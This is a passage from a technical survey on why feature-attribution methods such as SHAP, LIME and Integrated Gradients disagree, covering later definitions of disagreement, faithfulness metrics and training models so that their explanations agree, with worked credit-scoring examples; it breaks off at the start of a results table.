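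Other impossibility results have different conditions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives one for very simple functions with a group of correlated features, and contrasts these functions with the rich models that Bilodeau and colleagues assume. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Its computer-checked proof starts from the possibility that equally good models rank the features differently, so it concerns differences between models, not between methods.

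*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a more hopeful result about how much a user learns about a model from an explanation. Common explanations are uninformative when the user makes no assumptions about the model, or only weak ones, but they become informative once the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. In the capped example, someone who already knew that the score was linear in income could calculate the slope by dividing the attribution of 1 point by the income of 2, which gives 0.5.

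### Different questions, or a contradiction?

If two methods answer different questions, their results may differ without contradicting each other. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, argue that this is usually the case. They list among the field's misconceptions the beliefs that there is one best explanation technique and that explanation methods can be wrong. They reason that a simple explanation of a complicated model has to leave most of it out, so each technique describes one aspect and neglects others. Someone auditing a model and someone contesting a decision may need different techniques.

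In the capped credit score example, "slightly more income would change nothing" and "income supplied 1 of the 1.2 points" are both true, so the methods rank different features first without contradicting each other. Readers can check for a contradiction by writing out what each number means as a full sentence about the model.

But the same check shows that methods can be wrong. Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients can both be used to estimate what each feature adds relative to zero. Used that way, Gradient times Input gives income 0 and Integrated Gradients gives it 1. Removing income lowers the score from 1.2 to 0.2, so Gradient times Input is wrong by 1. Similarly, if two programs estimate the same Shapley values and return different numbers, at least one is wrong. Two methods can be defended as measuring different things only when someone can state what each one measures. Some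 later definitions of disagreement, such as the one in *GRANITE*, count only differences between explanations of comparable kinds.

Practitioners can reasonably reply that they asked only which features mattered most, and that both methods return a list of features with the largest number at the top. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed accepted that the values were not comparable but still expected the same top features in the same order. Some users do consider how widely an explanation applies; one participant in the online study rejected a gradient because there was "no reason to believe the gradient holds anywhere other than very locally". Many others do not, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that data scientists lack a clear mental model of what they can learn from Shapley values.

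People without training seem to treat almost any explanation as a ranking of which features mattered most. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Each person saw SHAP values, a counterfactual (the smallest changes that would produce a different result) and curves showing how the score would change as one feature varied. Only the SHAP values were meant to show how much each feature had contributed, but all nine people also ranked the features by the shape of the curves, and seven ranked them by whether they appeared in the counterfactual.

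Four of the nine made the opposite mistake with the SHAP values, using a feature's current contribution to predict what would happen if the feature changed. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this inference is unreliable.

Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these readings. People tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive, then either used the others to confirm it or ignored them. The sample was very small, and the study compared different kinds of explanation, not rival attribution methods. But if people confuse a curve with a ranking, they are even less likely to notice that two similar bar charts measure different things. In a later online study with 316 participants, Xuan and colleagues found that people recognised unsupported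 conclusions more often when a chatbot told them what the current explanation could not show and then offered one that could.

Explanations that do not contradict each other can still cause harm. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) notes that user studies have linked disagreement to confusion and lower trust, and that a dishonest company could justify unfair decisions by choosing whichever explanation suits it. A true explanation can mislead someone who applies it to the wrong question. Suppose the bank approves loans at a score of 1.3 and tells the applicant with a score of 1.2 that income mattered most. The applicant could double their income and still be refused, when one more year in the same job would have been enough.

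## Later definitions of disagreement, 2023 to 2026

The 2022 interview criteria depend only on features of the explanations that a user can see, namely which features rank highest, their order and their signs. The cause of a difference doesn't matter, so a changed baseline, too few samples and a software bug all count as disagreement if they reorder the top features. Some later researchers narrowed the definition by making the cause part of it, which excludes many differences that the interviewees would have counted. Others broadened it by applying one explanation method to different models, whereas Krishna and colleagues had looked at one model at a time.

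### Masking and interactions

*GRANITE* gives the most exact of the narrower definitions. It applies only to two explanations of the same kind, meaning that both are about one prediction or both are about the whole model, and both are about single features or both are about groups. Two such explanations disagree if and only if they differ because of the masking rule or because of how they credit interactions, which are effects that depend on two or more features together.

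This definition rests on a framework for sorting explanation methods by Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. Let $\nu(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known and a masking rule fills in the rest. Baseline masking inserts fixed values, marginal masking random values from the data, and conditional masking values that are likely given the known features. The framework also has three ways of crediting a feature $i$ from the full set $D$:

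| Effect | Formula | Treatment of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | $\nu(\{i\}) - \nu(\emptyset)$ | Leaves them out |
| Partial | The Shapley value of $i$ | Splits each one equally among its features |
| Full | $\nu(D) - \nu(D \setminus \{i\})$ | Gives all of it to every feature involved |

Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate this with the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, whose features are independent and have mean zero. At the input $(1, 1, 1)$, the pure effect of $x_1$ is 1 and its full effect is 3. Its Shapley value is $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}$, or about 1.83.

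The choice can also change the sign of a feature's attribution. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive Shapley value. It lowered the rating by itself but raised it in combination with "bad" and with "enjoyable".

### A model with one interaction

The example in *GRANITE* is the model

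$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4.$$

$X_1$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given $X_3$, $X_4$ follows a normal distribution with mean $X_3$ and variance 1, so $X_3$ and $X_4$ are correlated. The average output is 0.

Take the input $(2, 1, 1, 1)$, for which the output is $6 + 1 + 2 = 9$. With marginal masking, the attributions are:

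| Effect | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Partial (Shapley) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Full | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 15 |

The pure effect of $X_1$ is zero for every input. Someone who knows only that $X_1$ is 2 cannot tell whether the product adds 6 or subtracts 6, and the two cases average to zero. The full effect is $3x_1x_2$, because removing $X_1$ when the other features are known removes the whole product. By the 2022 criteria, these explanations disagree about the top feature, which is $X_4$ for the pure effects but $X_1$ or $X_2$ for the full ones.

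The choice of masking changes the attribution to $X_4$, even though $X_4$ enters the model without any interaction. Marginal masking gives it a pure effect of $2x_4$, which is 2 when $x_4 = 1$. Conditional masking adds the expected value of $X_3$ given $X_4$, which is about 0.76 here, so the attribution rises to 2.76.

*GRANITE* reduces these differences by dividing the inputs into regions and computing explanations separately in each. Within the region where $X_2$ is 1, the product $3X_1X_2$ equals $3X_1$. All three effects then give $X_1$ an attribution of 6 and $X_2$ an attribution of 0, since $X_2$ no longer varies. Splitting on $X_3$ removes the masking difference in the same way, because $X_4$ cannot carry information about a feature that is constant.

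To find such splits automatically, the method needs a number to minimise. For explanations $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ in a region $\Omega$, this is

$$\mathcal{R}_\Omega(\phi_1, \phi_2) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \Omega}\left[\sum_i \ell\bigl(\phi_1(i) - \phi_2(i)\bigr)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the absolute or squared difference. With squared differences, the distance between the pure and full effects in the example is 18 over all inputs and 0 after splitting on $X_2$. The formula uses the attribution values themselves, which 24 of the 25 interviewees had said they could not compare across methods. Here the comparison is legitimate, because every attribution in the framework for a single prediction is a change in the model's output and so has the same units.

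The split that produces this agreement also changes what the attributions explain. Before the split, the Shapley values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ were 3 each, and afterwards they are 6 and 0. The new values explain how this input differs from others with the same $X_2$, not from inputs in general. If $X_2$ recorded an applicant's sex, every regional explanation would give sex an attribution of zero, even though sex determines whether a high $X_1$ helps or hurts. Applicants would learn this only if the bank also told them how it had drawn the regions.

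### Bike rentals

*GRANITE* reports tests on hourly rentals from a bike-sharing scheme in 2011 and 2012, with ten features describing the time and weather. The method grows a decision tree whose branches are the regions, choosing each split to reduce the distance the most. It compares only pure and full effects, because Shapley values would need far more model evaluations.

One set of splits used the hour and whether the day was a working day. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Averaging over all days blurs these two patterns, so the pure effect of the hour fits neither kind of day well.

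The table shows how much of the original distance remained on test data after one, two and three levels of splits. Each range covers a gradient-boosted model, a neural network and a random forest.

| What differs between the explanations | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, single predictions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Masking, single predictions | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
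| Interactions, importance for accuracy | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Masking, importance for accuracy | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

Three levels give at most eight regions, so these are large reductions from few splits. They are somewhat smaller than they look, however. If the distance squares the differences, a remainder of 4 per cent means typical differences are still a fifth of their original size. Smaller regions also favour agreement by construction. In a region with only one input, masking would replace each value with itself, and every method would give every feature a contribution of zero. The minimum of 20 inputs per region is far from that extreme.

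The method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. When effects change smoothly, it may need so many regions that the result would be unreadable. The interaction between hour and temperature is smooth, and some of it remained after the splits.

### What the narrower definition covers

Unlike the 2022 criteria, this definition gives every disagreement an identifiable cause. *GRANITE* also proves that when two explanations share a masking rule, their difference is a weighted sum of interactions. With marginal masking, a gap between a feature's pure and full effects therefore shows that the model combines that feature with others.

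The same reading fails for conditional masking, where correlated features create interactions in $\nu$ even if the model is linear. Fumagalli and colleagues give an example with four features, one of which the model's formula does not use. When all the features had a correlation of 0.9, conditional masking gave all four similarly high pure effects, including the unused one. Their full effects were small, because any three of the features contain most of the information in the fourth.

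Of the six methods that Krishna and colleagues compared, the definition fully covers only KernelSHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that LIME is related to SHAP but does not fully fit their framework, and that some gradient-based methods divide effects more finely than it does. For example, for the function $x_1^2x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, the framework treats the whole output of 1 as a single interaction, which Shapley values split in half. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ two thirds and $x_2$ one third because $x_1$ has a higher power, and no combination of masking and effect in the framework produces that split. Vanilla Gradient measures a rate of change, which is not one of the framework's three kinds of effect.

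Under this definition, two runs of KernelSHAP that differ because of sampling noise also do not disagree. This is sensible for a theory of methods, but it does not help the person who receives the explanations.

### Comparable settings only

Sarpong and Commey set a stricter condition in their 2026 survey. In their view, a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share four choices:

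- the value function $\nu$, which includes the masking rule
- the baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input, for methods that follow one
- the distribution of altered inputs, for methods that use one

They write that "disagreement under different choices reflects the choices, not the model". By this standard, Vanilla Gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. Read literally, the condition means that none of the 15 pairs of methods measured in 2022 can count as disagreeing about the model, because even LIME and KernelSHAP, the most similar pair in design, weight the altered inputs differently.

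Their protocol for investigating a disagreement has four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the same class score, and use the same features.
2. Compare the value functions and the baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more computation.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks reveal no mismatch.

The protocol is looser than the principle because it leaves out the path. For example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the credit differently for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Both methods explain the same output from the same zero baseline, and both results are exact, so the difference counts as a substantive disagreement under the protocol. Under the principle, it merely reflects the path that Integrated Gradients follows and Shapley values do not.

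The principle also has a logical problem, because it implies that no disagreement that actually occurs could be informative about the model. Sarpong and Commey describe an attribution method as a function specified by these choices, and they trace disagreements to differences in the choices. Two methods that shared all of them would therefore return the same numbers, apart from numerical error.

A difference in the choices can reveal much about the model. For the word "but", the pure effect and the Shapley value had opposite signs because the model responds to combinations of words. If the model had simply added up a score for each word, the two values would have been equal. In the capped credit score, the gap between the gradient and Integrated Gradients shows that additional income no longer raises the score. The defensible part of the rule is that such a difference is not evidence of an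 error in either method.

The protocol is more useful in practice than the principle. A developer who follows it will catch mismatches that the 2022 criteria would have counted as disagreement. The survey's ten-item reporting checklist covers other easily missed sources of mismatch, such as whether a program explained a probability or the raw score behind it, and whether it took absolute values before drawing the chart. The protocol serves users less well. A loan applicant given two conflicting reasons for a refusal cannot see the baselines and would learn only that the reasons were not comparable.

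### Explanations that all good models share

A bank can usually train many models that predict about equally well, and the explanations of their predictions for the same applicant may differ even if the bank uses the same attribution method with the same settings. Several researchers also call this disagreement, although it is between models rather than methods.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, which appeared in a journal in 2023, proposed to keep only the statements on which all good models agree. Laberge and Pequignot later co-wrote *GRANITE*, so the wider and narrower uses of the word do not come from rival camps. The good models here are the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a chosen type whose error on the data is at most a tolerance $\epsilon$. Feature $i$ ranks no higher than feature $j$ if

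$$|\phi_i(h, x)| \le |\phi_j(h, x)| \quad \text{for every model } h \text{ in the set.}$$

The method first drops any feature whose attribution is positive in some of the models and negative in others. The remaining features form a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs are left unordered.

Laberge and colleagues illustrate the idea with simulated data in which the outcome depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ in exactly the same way, less on $x_3$, and not at all on $x_4$. They trained five accurate neural networks and explained one prediction with SHAP. Four networks ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$, while the fifth, which had the second-lowest test error of the five, ranked $x_1$ above $x_2$. Averaging the attributions gives 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, which suggests a difference that does not exist in the data. The partial order leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unordered, places both above $x_3$, and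 drops $x_4$, whose attribution varied in sign between the networks.

Laberge and colleagues require unanimity both out of caution and to avoid a technical problem with majority votes. Suppose one model ranks the features $a, b, c$, another $b, c, a$, and a third $c, a, b$. Two of the three put $a$ above $b$, two put $b$ above $c$, and two put $c$ above $a$, so a majority vote produces a circle instead of a ranking. Unanimous statements can never conflict in this way. The drawback is that a single model can rule out a statement that 999 others support. They accept this because that model is also good by the chosen standard.

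On real data, the partial orders kept a useful amount:

- For house prices, they allowed 200 dollars of extra error. For one of the most expensive houses, every model put overall quality first, while three other features had no order among themselves. For the cheapest house, the best model counted the missing garage against the price, but other good models did not, so the garage dropped out.
- For the risk scores in COMPAS, they compared a 22-year-old Black defendant, whom the software had scored 6 out of 10, with a 54-year-old white defendant who had scored 3 despite a longer record. The best-fitting model gave race a positive attribution. Some models whose loss was at most 2 per cent higher gave it a negative one. All of them put age first.
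- For predicting whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, they considered every forest made of at least 798 out of 1,000 trees. The partial orders kept 54 per cent of the statements about signs and rankings that a single known best model would have allowed.

The COMPAS result shows that a model can reproduce the scores fairly well without counting race against the younger defendant. Laberge and colleagues had no access to the real software, which uses 137 features, and modelled its scores with seven, so the result does not establish what the software did. Someone auditing a particular model needs an explanation of that model, which makes other models' explanations irrelevant. Those explanations matter more to someone who wants to learn about the world from the data, because one model's feature ranking may be an accident of training.

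Whether a statement holds also depends on the tolerance, and there is no agreed way to set it. The method supports additive models, kernel regression and random forests, but not neural networks, whose Rashomon sets may be too large to estimate.

### Does the type of model decide?

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured disagreement between models' SHAP explanations and attributed it to the type of model. The study trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, with three random seeds each. It kept the test cases that all five models assigned to the same class, about 68 per cent, and compared the models' explanations of them in pairs, making 93,510 comparisons. It defined disagreement as 1 minus Spearman's coefficient and called it substantial when the coefficient was below 0.5.

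By this measure, 35.4 per cent of the comparisons disagreed substantially. The mean correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The overall percentage therefore depends on the mix of models, and six of the ten pairs consisted of two tree-based models.

A further experiment included neural networks:

| Models compared | Mean correlation | Below 0.5 |
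|---|---|---|
| Linear with linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree with tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural with neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear with tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural with tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear with neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The pattern fits linear and tree-based models well but hardly fits neural networks, which agreed with each other only slightly more than with the other types. Thackshanaramana acknowledges this limitation and suggests that networks with different random starts converge to different solutions.

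The study's main evidence for a causal role is weaker than it looks. On identical training data, two tree-based XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a mean correlation of 0.369. Thackshanaramana concludes that training noise explains none of the gap. But XGBoost makes no random choices with its default settings, so changing the seed reproduces the same model. The experiment probably compared each model with itself, which would guarantee a perfect correlation.

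The SHAP method also changed with the type of model. The tree-based models got their attributions from TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values exactly for trees, while the logistic regression used KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples. Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP comes in two versions with different masking rules, which give different results on correlated features. If the trees used the version that follows their training splits, part of the gap comes from masking. Sampling noise may also contribute, at least on the dataset with 856 features, where KernelSHAP had barely more samples than attributions to estimate. That dataset had one of the highest rates of disagreement, 61.4 per cent.

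A check with LIME, which treats both types of model identically, suggests the same. The gap between tree–tree and tree–linear correlations was 0.078 on five datasets, compared with 0.261 for SHAP on all 24 datasets. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of linear approximations, which is also possible. Under either explanation, the type of model seems to matter, but probably less than the headline comparison suggests.

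Some gap is expected in theory because a linear model's Shapley value for a feature depends only on that feature, while a tree can make the effect of education depend on experience. Thackshanaramana proves that the gap persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains an interaction, and states that it vanishes if the relationship is purely additive. The second claim is too strong, because if risk is high for both the young and the old, a tree can follow the curve and a straight line cannot, even without an interaction.

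The study's models agreed only on the predicted class, although it describes them as equivalent in their predictions. One model may have given a defendant a 51 per cent risk and another 95 per cent. Two models that returned the same number for every possible input would be the same function, so their exact Shapley values under the same masking rule would be identical. Disagreement of this kind therefore always means that the models' outputs differ for some input, as those of the two newsgroup classifiers did in 2016.

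The disagreement can still be harmful. For 200 people in a census dataset, XGBoost consistently relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag only the logistic regression, so a company's choice between the two models would also determine the outcome of the audit.

### The same explanations under each definition

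The linear credit score $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ shows how far the definitions differ. For the low-income applicant in the earlier example, changing only the masking rule changes the Shapley values from $(0.3, 2.0)$ with a zero baseline to $(-2.7, 0.05)$ with reference data that average $(1, 3.9)$.

In a contrasting example from Thackshanaramana, two models rated the same defendant high-risk. For XGBoost, prior convictions had a weight of 0.38 and age 0.24, followed by the charge, juvenile felonies and sex. For logistic regression, age had a weight of 0.42 and prior convictions 0.29, followed by sex, the charge and race.

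| Definition | Credit score: one model, two masking rules | Defendant: two models, one kind of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 criteria | Disagree on the top feature, the order and the sign of income | Different top features, but the criteria were for one model |
| *GRANITE* | Disagree, because of masking | No disagreement, because the models differ |
| Sarpong and Commey | Not informative about the model, because the baselines differ | Not comparable, because the outputs differ |
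| Laberge and colleagues | Not covered | No order between age and prior convictions, and both above the rest |
| Thackshanaramana | Not covered | Correlation of about 0.7, so not substantial |

The last conclusion contradicts the study, which reports a correlation of 0.30 between the defendant's two explanations and uses them as an example of substantial disagreement. The printed weights give a correlation of about 0.7 when features missing from a list count as zero. The main reason for the rating still changes from prior convictions in one explanation to age in the other, but this change barely affects a rank correlation over all the features.

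The credit applicant's two explanations disagree under both the 2022 criteria and *GRANITE*, but the two definitions give different results for some other applicants of the same bank. Someone with twice the average income and six years in the job gets $(6, 3)$ from the zero baseline and $(3, 1.05)$ from the reference data. Both explanations rank income first and give both features positive signs, so a data scientist from the interviews would see no disagreement. By the distance in *GRANITE*, with absolute differences, each applicant's two explanations are 4.95 points apart. Changing the baseline shifts every applicant's attributions by the same amounts, but it changes the order or a sign only for some applicants.

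Consensus among models cannot replace agreement between methods. Suppose the bank has a second model that predicts equally well, $2.9x_1 + 0.6x_2$. For the low-income applicant, its attributions are $(0.29, 2.4)$ from the zero baseline and $(-2.61, 0.06)$ from the reference data. Both models put years in the job first with the zero baseline and income first with the reference data. The partial order of Laberge and colleagues would give a unanimous ranking in each case, but the two rankings would be opposites.

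## Whether disagreement can and should be resolved

When two attributions conflict, one remedy is to measure which is more faithful to the model and discard the other. Researchers have proposed many faithfulness metrics, but these can also conflict with each other.

### Do faithfulness metrics agree?

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three metrics on one synthetic and four public tabular datasets. They explained each model's predictions with Deep-SHAP, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, using four different baselines for each, and added a set of random numbers as a thirteenth candidate. Each metric then ranked the candidates:

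- PGI (prediction gap on important features) adds noise to the top-k features and records how far the prediction moves. A larger change is better.
- ABC (area under the ablation curve) alters the features in order of importance and records how the model's performance falls.
- BND (bottleneck distance) compares the overall shape of one candidate's explanations with the shapes of all the others. A smaller distance is better.

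The metrics' rankings correlated poorly for both logistic regressions and three-layer neural networks. Barr and colleagues concluded that users cannot tell whether they have chosen the right method and baseline.

However, BND is a poor test of faithfulness, because it rewards an explanation for resembling the others. It uses agreement to evaluate explanations, a practice that Neely and colleagues criticised in 2021. Barr and colleagues concede that if most candidate explanations are bad, BND will probably pick a bad one.

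The other two metrics, ABC and PGI, conflict less than the paper's title suggests. Barr and colleagues list each metric's three best candidates, and ABC and PGI have the same three in the same order on all five datasets. Two unrelated rankings of 13 candidates would match this way on a single dataset once in 1,716 times. The list may contain a mistake, since it does not match the totals in the text, and the two metrics did differ over the full rankings.

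PGI can also give conflicting results as k changes. Barr and colleagues used it to choose a baseline for Integrated Gradients on a dataset of spam emails with 57 features. Examples from the opposite class scored best when k was 11 or less, a sample of the training data scored best from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature scored best above 41.

Barr and colleagues tested the metrics on a logistic regression, whose exact explanations are known, by assigning a growing share of those explanations to the wrong inputs. Only ABC's score got steadily worse, as a valid metric's should. BND's score hardly changed until more than half of the explanations were misplaced.

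Chan, Kong and Liang had already proposed a general version of this check in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022). They define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers explanation $u$ to explanation $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v).$$

Faithfulness metrics have been tested by comparing supposedly faithful explanations with random ones. This is an easy test, and a metric that passes it may still not show whether LIME or KernelSHAP is more faithful. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution for images that outscored leading methods on existing metrics. The survey traces this weakness to the metrics' use of altered images, which may look unlike anything the model saw in training.

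### Newer benchmarks

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark, found more agreement. It applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to models that read scanned documents. Several faithfulness metrics correlated moderately to strongly with one another. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with the rest, and Saifullah and colleagues consider them unreliable.

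This partly answers Barr and colleagues, but metrics can agree because they share a design, just as methods can. Several of the metrics in *DocXEval* replace features with a baseline in order of importance. Occlusion, which also replaces parts of the input with a baseline, performed best overall. Han and colleagues found in 2022 that methods do best on tests that alter inputs the way the methods do, so occlusion may have had an advantage.

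Disagreement remained even among the three best-scoring methods, which were Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and an attention-based method. For one model that sorts scanned pages by type, up to 80 per cent of the features that the attention-based method ranked as most important came from the page image, while most of those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest came from the text. A developer comparing the two would still not know whether the model relies more on the words or the layout.

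A method's success on one benchmark is also weak evidence about other data. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. They concluded that explanation quality depends mainly on the dataset's complexity and feature distribution. *XAI-Units* (2025), which offers unit tests for attribution methods, points out that most metrics can only compare methods with one another.

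Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different metrics and reporting where they conflict. This is more honest than reporting only one metric, but the user still has to choose.

### Choosing a metric by its purpose

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that no metric is correct for every use, because metrics test different claims about the model. Of two common metrics, for example, sufficiency tests whether the model's score stays high when only the features named in an explanation are kept, and comprehensiveness tests whether the score falls when those features are removed.

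Suppose a lender's model gives 0.6 points to anyone who has savings or a guarantor, and another 0.3 points for a permanent job. An applicant with all three scores 0.9, and two explanations each name one reason:

| Reason named | Score with only this | Score without it | Better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.6 | 0.9 | Sufficiency |
| Permanent job | 0.3 | 0.6 | Comprehensiveness |

Savings alone keep most of the score, but removing them changes nothing because the guarantor remains. Both metrics are calculated correctly. They disagree because one measures whether savings were enough for most of the score, and the other measures whether the score depended on them.

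Shanklin and colleagues ask what a reader is supposed to learn from an explanation. Their case study is the notice in which US lenders must state the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. They examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing those reasons. The procedure computes Shapley values against an approved applicant's profile and names the factors with the largest contributions.

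The purpose of the notice helps determine which baseline to use. Applicants need to know where they fell short of approval, so Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing them with someone who only just qualifies. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, although its published example uses a much stronger applicant as the baseline.

Knowing the purpose of an explanation does not determine how to treat interactions between features. In one of their examples, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor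 in the notice. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has the opposite fault, since it can overlook factors that matter. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any blame. A clear purpose can therefore rule out some explanations and still leave more than one.

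### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to prevent disagreement instead of judging it afterwards. Neural networks normally learn by minimising a loss that measures only their prediction errors. Schwarzschild and colleagues add a term for the agreement between Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\bigl[\mu\, s(E_1,E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1,E_2)\bigr].$$

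Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the prediction loss, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two attributions, $s$ is their Spearman correlation and $p$ their Pearson correlation. A higher $\lambda$ gives more weight to agreement, and a higher $\mu$ shifts weight from the features' exact scores to their order. The paper has a plus sign before the second term, but minimising that version would make the explanations disagree more, so the minus sign is presumably correct.

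Each training step has four parts:

1. The network makes its predictions, and the program computes the prediction loss.
2. The program computes both attributions for each example.
3. It calculates the two correlations. Ranks change in sudden jumps, which gradient-based training cannot use, so the program replaces them with a smooth approximation.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to lower the prediction loss and raise the correlations.

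Step 4 needs explanations that can be differentiated, which is one reason for choosing two gradient-based methods.

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on three datasets with six or seven features each. On California house prices with $\lambda = 0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87 to 96 per cent. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was part of the loss, rose from 56 to 79 per cent. Random rankings would score 50 per cent, so SmoothGrad and LIME went from almost no agreement to a fair amount.

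The starting figure of 87 per cent is surprisingly high for two methods that disagreed consistently on COMPAS. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe Integrated Gradients as the average gradient along a path. If their code did not multiply that average by each feature's distance from the baseline, the two methods would have been much more alike from the start.

Accuracy fell only slightly. The drop was less than two percentage points on a dataset about electricity prices, and the networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets. However, the networks with $\lambda = 0.5$ trained for 50 passes through the data and the ordinary ones for only 30, so some of the change in accuracy or agreement could be due to the longer training.

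This method changes the model, not the explanation methods, so a bank could not use it to find out why its present network refused an applicant. The bank would have to replace that network, and the explanations would then agree about the new one, which computes a different function. The regional splitting in *GRANITE* also raises agreement, but it keeps the model and changes which inputs the explanation compares.

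Schwarzschild and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, but to check whether the explanations had become useless, they added random features to the data and counted how often one ranked in the top five. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8 to 9.1 per cent of cases, compared with more than 98 per cent for random rankings. For SmoothGrad on a bank-marketing dataset, it fell from 43.1 to less than 1 per cent.

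The explanations had not become meaningless, but the result does not show that they had become more faithful. A network can learn to use a random feature by accident, and a faithful explanation would then include it. The new loss may have made networks rely less on random features without making their explanations more accurate.

Simpler models are also not enough to produce agreement. Networks trained for agreement did become closer to linear, but when Schwarzschild and colleagues made other networks more linear with weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, agreement hardly improved. Vanilla Gradient and Gradient times Input disagreed even on the linear credit score.

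### Combining several explanations

*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) combines the explanations instead of changing the model. The simplest way to combine them is to average the ranks that the methods give each feature. AGREE gives more weight to methods that agree with the others, using a measure called case alignment.

To compare methods A and B on one case $Q$, AGREE finds the nearest neighbours $C_i$ of $Q$ according to A, meaning the cases whose explanations by A are most similar to A's explanation of $Q$. It then checks whether B's explanations of these cases are also similar to B's explanation of $Q$:

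$$\text{CaseAlign}(A,B,Q) = \frac{\sum_i \bigl(1-D_A(Q,C_i)\bigr)\,a_i}{\sum_i \bigl(1-D_A(Q,C_i)\bigr)}.$$

$D_A$ is the distance between two explanations by A. The number $a_i$ is 1 if $C_i$ is the closest case to $Q$ according to B, and 0 if it is the farthest. A method's confidence is its average alignment with all the methods, in both directions. The combined explanation is meant to average the methods' ranks, weighted by confidence. But the weights cancel out in the printed formula, leaving a plain average, so the software must do something slightly different.

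Case alignment can be high even when two methods conflict completely. Suppose method B always ranks the features in the reverse of method A's order. Cases with similar explanations by A then have equally similar explanations by B, so the alignment is as high as if the methods were identical. Pirie and colleagues found that case alignment stayed high on a text dataset with 500 features, while feature agreement fell almost to zero, and they regard this as a strength. But feature agreement should be low when two lists share few top features, and the reversed rankings show that methods can have high case alignment without agreeing about which features matter.

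Pirie and colleagues tested the combined explanations of neural networks on eight datasets. They used the explanations to weight the features in a nearest-neighbour predictor, which predicts a case's outcome from the most similar known cases. If the explanations identify the important features, the predictor should do well. The table shows the results for local explanations, with squared error for the first two datasets (lower is better) and accuracy for the rest.

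| Dataset | No weights | Average of ranks | AGREE | Best single method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
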